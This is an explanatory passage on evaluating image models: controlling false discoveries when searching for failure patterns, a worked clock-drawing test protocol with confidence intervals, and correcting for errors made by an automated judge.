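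Marcus says it took him less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures. Any one of them is enough to refute a claim that a model always succeeds. But it is harder to justify describing failures found by searching through many prompts as a pattern, such as "the model can't draw clocks made of stone".

Suppose a model fails on 10% of clock requests whatever the material, and a tester tries 200 materials with ten pictures each. By chance, two or three materials will produce at least four failures out of ten. A report that mentioned only these would make the model seem to have a special problem with slate or cheese. New pictures of slate clocks would very probably show the usual 10% failure rate.

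*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automated searches make this kind of mistake. It distinguishes failure cases, which are individual examples, from failure modes, which are patterns that predict further failures. In the experiments, one model queried another and proposed patterns in the second model's behaviour. The tasks included finding when an image model draws mostly cats of a certain colour, and when it can accurately mirror a pattern. The researchers then tried to reproduce each proposed pattern with 100 new queries.

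The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported patterns that are not real. For existing search methods that relied on a model's judgment, with no statistical test, the estimated rate ranged from 40% to nearly 100%.

The simplest remedy that Madras and colleagues tested has three steps.

1. Spend half the queries on the search, which may propose up to K patterns.
2. Spend the other half testing each proposed pattern on new outputs. Convert the resulting p-value into a score, E = κp<sup>κ−1</sup>, with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1.
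3. Report the k highest-scoring patterns, where k is the largest number for which the k-th score is at least K/(kα). Here α is the false discovery rate that the tester will tolerate.

With K = 10 and α = 0.1, a single pattern needs a score of 100 to be reported, but if five patterns all reach 20, the tester can report all five. This rule reduced the false discovery rate to around the target of 0.1, but it also led to 36% fewer true discoveries on average. The researchers' own method, DISCO, finds more true patterns, partly by basing the threshold on the number of patterns it actually tests. Neither method guarantees that a pattern will hold for prompts written differently.

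### A protocol for clocks

Suppose a tester combines these precautions to find out whether an image model has captured the coupling between a clock's hands. The tester varies three incidental features: the time (10:10 or an unusual time), the material (metal or stone) and the style (photograph or woodcut). The tester then generates 20 images for each of the eight combinations.

Before generating any of them, the tester makes four decisions.

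- An output counts as valid only if it has a dial and two hands, each hand is within 6° of its correct position for the requested time, and the material and style are as requested.
- For each output at an unusual time, a program draws a time at random and keeps it secret until the test. It excludes times such as 1:50, when the hands look much as they do at 10:10. The prompt states the time but not the angles.
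- The model must first show that it can draw other objects in stone and as woodcuts, much as CF-World requires a good factual picture.
- The main comparison is between the usual setting and the one in which all three features change.

A vision-language model then judges the 160 pictures, with these results:

| Time | Material | Style | Accepted out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Metal | Photograph | 18 |
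| 10:10 | Stone | Photograph | 17 |
| 10:10 | Metal | Woodcut | 16 |
| 10:10 | Stone | Woodcut | 15 |
| Unusual | Metal | Photograph | 10 |
| Unusual | Stone | Photograph | 10 |
| Unusual | Metal | Woodcut | 9 |
| Unusual | Stone | Woodcut | 9 |

With so few pictures per setting, the rates are imprecise. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p̂ from n outputs, with z = 1.96, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

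For 18 out of 20, this gives 70% to 97%, and for 9 out of 20 it gives 26% to 66%. The interval for the difference is 16 to 65 percentage points, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance, but it could be modest or very large.

The other six settings help identify which change mattered. The judge accepted 66 of the 80 pictures at 10:10 and 38 of the 80 at unusual times. The differences for material (53 and 51) and style (55 and 49) are small enough to be chance. If the tester had compared only the usual setting with the most unusual one, they might have blamed stone or woodcuts.

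Choosing the main comparison beforehand matters more when the results are less extreme. Suppose the true rate of valid pictures is 90% in every setting. The chance of getting 14 or fewer valid pictures out of 20 in a given setting is about 1%, but the chance that at least one of the seven unusual settings does this badly is about 8%. A tester who notices such a setting afterwards should repeat the test there with new pictures before reporting a weakness.

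So far, these figures treat every verdict as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for a judge's mistakes, using an older formula from medical screening. Let q₁ be the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p̂ of all outputs, the estimated true rate is

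θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The judge accepted 104 of the 160 pictures, or 65%. If it accepts 95% of valid pictures and 20% of invalid ones, then q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.80, so the true share of valid pictures is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45/0.75 = 60%.

A judge with these error rates overestimates the true rate when it is below 80% and underestimates it when it is above 80%, so differences between settings look smaller than they are. Correcting for this changes the rates for the two kinds of time from 82.5% to about 83% and from 47.5% to about 37%.

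The error rates are also estimates, based on pictures that people have judged too. If people checked 50 valid and 50 invalid pictures, the 95% interval for the overall rate of 60% would be roughly 48% to 72%, compared with 50% to 70% if the error rates were known exactly.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in every setting, which may not hold. The denominator of the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this value was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Fiedler found that applying one correction to both models could make the less accurate model appear better with high confidence.

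The same problem could arise with clocks. If a judge that expects 10:10 accepted 40% of the invalid pictures at unusual times, the true rate at those times would be about 14% instead of 37%. If the judge were instead too strict with unfamiliar dials, accepting 60% of valid pictures and 5% of invalid ones, the true rate would be about 77%, and most of the apparent drop would come from the judge. People should therefore check a sample of both accepted and rejected pictures from each setting.

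The wrong clocks can help explain the result. If most of the rejected pictures for unusual times show 10:10, the model has probably fallen back on the typical picture. If the minute hand is right but the hour hand points exactly at a numeral, the model has linked the requested time to the hands but not the hour hand's position to the minute hand's. A tester who records only "valid" or "invalid" would have to go back to the pictures to tell these errors apart.
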